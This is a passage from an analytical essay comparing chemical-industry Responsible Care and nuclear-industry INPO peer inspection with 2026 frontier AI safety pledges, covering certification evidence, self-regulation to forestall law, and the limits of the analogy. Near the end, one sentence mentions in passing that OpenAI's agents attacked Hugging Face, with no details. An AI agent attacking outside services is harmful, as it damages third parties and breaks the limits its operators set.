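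Their data partly fit this account. In 1990, companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than others of their size in the same sector, worked in a dirtier sector, were larger or had a well-known name. But the association dates from 1872 and imposed Responsible Care on its existing members, so most of its dirty companies had not joined to benefit from the programme's good reputation.

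The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide a better test. They too were somewhat dirtier than companies that stayed out, but King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving.

Responsible Care's problem was that its members did not improve faster than other companies. Having members that polluted heavily was not in itself a failure, since a programme that cleaned up the worst polluters would do more good than one whose members were already clean.

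AI safety pledges have attracted a different mix of companies. The signatories include the developers of the most powerful models, much as Responsible Care included companies in the dirtiest lines of business. But the leading developers in the Frontier Model Forum scored better than other signatories of the White House commitments. Adverse selection is a more plausible worry for the 2026 White House accord, because some of its signatories had previously shown little interest in outside audits.

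### What outside certification changed

The association later tightened the programme. In 2002 it replaced the codes with a management system and added a security programme that required third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required members to obtain third-party certification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a government report credited King's research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. King also lists impartial checks, an outside threat and a forum for changing the rules among the features of effective programmes.

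Later studies found little sign that certification helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010, using a statistical method meant to correct for companies choosing whether to join. It found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

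These results do not rule out an effect too small to detect, especially on accidents, which are rare. Still, they matter for anyone who expects outside auditors to fix AI pledges. One possible explanation is that the certifiers checked whether a company had a management system, not how much it polluted, in which case certification was the chemical industry's equivalent of a compliance review.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017. Emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2%, while the number of facilities reporting them rose by 14%. Without the same figures for non-members, it is impossible to tell what the programme contributed.

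### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. INPO has no legal authority. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and can shut them down.

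*Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO worked in about 2010. It inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from utilities, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks on site and several more on preparation and review. INPO paid its own staff industry salaries, so, unlike many government agencies, it could compete for experts.

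INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or a 4. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1.

The grades also affected utilities' insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own, could see the grades and charged well-rated sites less. It required its policyholders to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever left.

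Peer pressure alone could be slow when a plant ignored INPO. From December 1984, INPO repeatedly reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO's criticism clearly mattered, but the change in leadership took more than three years and required a regulator with the power to close the plant.

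Each chief executive learned at the private meeting how every competitor had performed on the same measure, whereas an AI developer usually sees at most a summary of a rival's audit.

The public, however, did not see INPO's grades. INPO told GAO, Congress's audit office, that publicity would make utilities less candid and encourage them to aim for the legal minimum (*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991). But in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC issue such notices anyway. The campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's own assessments and concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems INPO had raised, in a report covered by Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*.

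In 1991, the US General Accounting Office found no evidence that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was relying on the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in place of its own inspections. In 1982, however, the NRC had cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. Self-regulation can therefore unintentionally weaken public oversight.

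### How much INPO achieved

The best-known account, *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), draws on more than a hundred interviews. The title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. Rees credits INPO with a large part in transforming safety standards and management.

Nuclear safety improved. *Changing Business as Usual* reports fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents since the 1980s. It cautiously concludes that INPO "does appear to have helped".

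That caution is justified, because every utility belonged to INPO, which left no non-members for comparison. The NRC was also changing its own inspections over the same years, and the Three Mile Island accident had just badly frightened the utilities. Interviews and cases such as Peach Bottom are good evidence that INPO could change what a company did, but much weaker evidence of how many accidents it prevented.

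Peer inspection did not catch everything either. In 2002, more than 20 years after INPO was founded, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel. SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* reports that senior NRC officials had delayed closing the plant for inspection, partly to avoid hurting its finances.

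The disappointing results for Responsible Care come from statistical comparisons with non-members, while the encouraging results for INPO come mostly from a case history, which is weaker evidence. Some of the apparent difference between the programmes could therefore be due to how researchers studied them.

King and Lenox nevertheless offer plausible reasons why INPO might have done better. It had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was, in a phrase they take from Rees, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

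### Self-regulation to forestall law

Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. In the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, Basta mentions the common view that Responsible Care began as an attempt to prevent a wave of regulation after Bhopal. Critics accuse AI developers of making safety commitments for the same reason.

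Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, work out when this strategy succeeds. In their model, citizens can get a stricter law, but organising and lobbying for it takes effort. Companies can avoid the law by voluntarily doing enough that citizens no longer find the campaign worthwhile.

Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 4, for a net gain of 6. Fighting the law and then complying with it would cost the industry 8. If the industry instead adopts a voluntary programme that is worth 6 to the public and costs 5, the law would add only 4 more, which equals the cost of the campaign. The public stops campaigning and still gains 6, while the industry saves 3. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, because somebody gains and nobody loses. Maxwell and colleagues set out the conditions under which self-regulation produces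 this result, taking into account the costs of influencing policy.

They also found that companies cut their toxic releases more where the threat of regulation had grown, which they measured by rising membership of conservation groups. If AI developers respond in the same way, their voluntary pledges should be stronger when legislation is a credible prospect and weaken as that prospect fades.

The result is less reassuring if campaigning is very hard. If the burden of campaigning is 7 instead of 4, a programme worth only 3 is enough to prevent the law. The public is no worse off than if it had campaigned for the law, but it gets half as much as before. An industry can therefore promise less if it can make legislation harder to pass.

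The public also has to know what the programme is worth. If people believe it is worth 6 when it is worth 2, they give up a law that would have left them 4 better off. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced demand for stricter rules among voters, activists and government officials. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. A vague AI pledge that all the leading developers sign could therefore do more to prevent legislation than a demanding one that only two sign.

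*Changing Business as Usual* describes how American electric utilities opposed regulation of toxic coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan, after which the federal environmental agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The chapter also criticises the American Petroleum Institute for lobbying for oil companies while writing safety standards that the government adopted as regulations. Industry representatives told a commission that these standards increasingly reflected what almost every company could already do. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could also set standards this low if governments copied its rules without testing them.

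Companies also take a risk when they regulate themselves. Lyon and Maxwell argue in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (2016) that a company that voluntarily does a lot reveals that it can comply easily, so regulators may demand more of it than of its rivals if legislation passes anyway. An AI developer that shows how well outside evaluators can work inside a company may later be required to allow them. Amodei wants such requirements, but a developer that doesn't want them has a reason to keep its good practices quiet.

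### How far the AI industry is comparable

| Feature | Chemicals, 1990s | Nuclear power | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies taking part | 130 to 160, out of about 1,500 | All 26 utilities (about 2010) | Six in the White House accord |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Uncertain |
| Regulator in the background | Pollution law, but no role in the programme | Can close a plant | Fines under state laws, but no licensing by statute |
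| Measurable outcomes | Toxic releases | Emergency shutdowns, radiation exposure | Few |
| Speed of change | Slow | Slow | Very fast |
| Foreign rivals | Yes | Hardly any | Yes |

AI most resembles nuclear power in having few companies. Six chief executives could meet privately even more easily than 26, and each could monitor the other five.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that AI developers also share a reputation, since a disaster at one could bring a public backlash against all. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the Frontier Model Forum is still far from resembling INPO, and proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer like NEIL. American reactor operators had shared liability for each other's major accidents since 1975, but did not set up an effective body to police themselves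 until after Three Mile Island. Trout therefore doubts that shared liability would be enough unless companies also paid premiums in advance.

The comparison is nevertheless weak on shared reputation, because an AI developer might gain customers when a competitor has an accident, which a nuclear utility did not. Investors, at least, still seem to distinguish between AI developers, since Anthropic's record stock market debut came only months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

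Competition also limits what companies can tell each other. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* explains why INPO's methods would be hard to copy in offshore drilling, where companies use varied technology, guard trade secrets and have more reason than regulated utilities to fear antitrust law. All three obstacles apply to AI developers. They might not want a rival's engineers inspecting their training methods for two weeks, so they would probably need independent inspectors, whereas INPO could borrow staff from its members.

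INPO also benefited because safety and profit often went together: a plant with fewer emergency shutdowns sells more electricity. Trout similarly argues that AI developers have commercial reasons to fix frequent faults, such as invented facts, but much weaker ones to prevent rare catastrophes. INPO's record is therefore encouraging for pledges on security and reliability, but it provides little evidence about pledges to delay a model, because neither older programme asked its members for a comparable commitment.

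The chemical industry is a better guide to how one might evaluate AI pledges. King and Lenox admit that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because it relied on reports that the law required from members and non-members alike. AI also has no standard unit of harm comparable to pounds of arsenic released. Incident reports under the new state laws could become a partial substitute if companies counted incidents in the same way. But chemical releases are a routine harm, and a fall in the number of small AI incidents would not prove that a catastrophe had become less likely.

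Foreign competition makes INPO's success harder to repeat in AI. American utilities did not have to worry about losing customers to Chinese competitors while they retrained their operators. American AI developers do have Chinese competitors, and none of them signed the White House accord. Responsible Care spread to 53 countries, so a voluntary programme can cross borders, but the American evidence gives little reason to think that joining it changed what companies did.

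Both programmes also developed slowly. INPO took about nine years to show, at Peach Bottom, that a utility could not ignore it without consequences, and Responsible Care took 16 years to require certification. Reactors changed little between INPO inspections, but an AI developer inspected every two years would have replaced most of its models since the previous visit.
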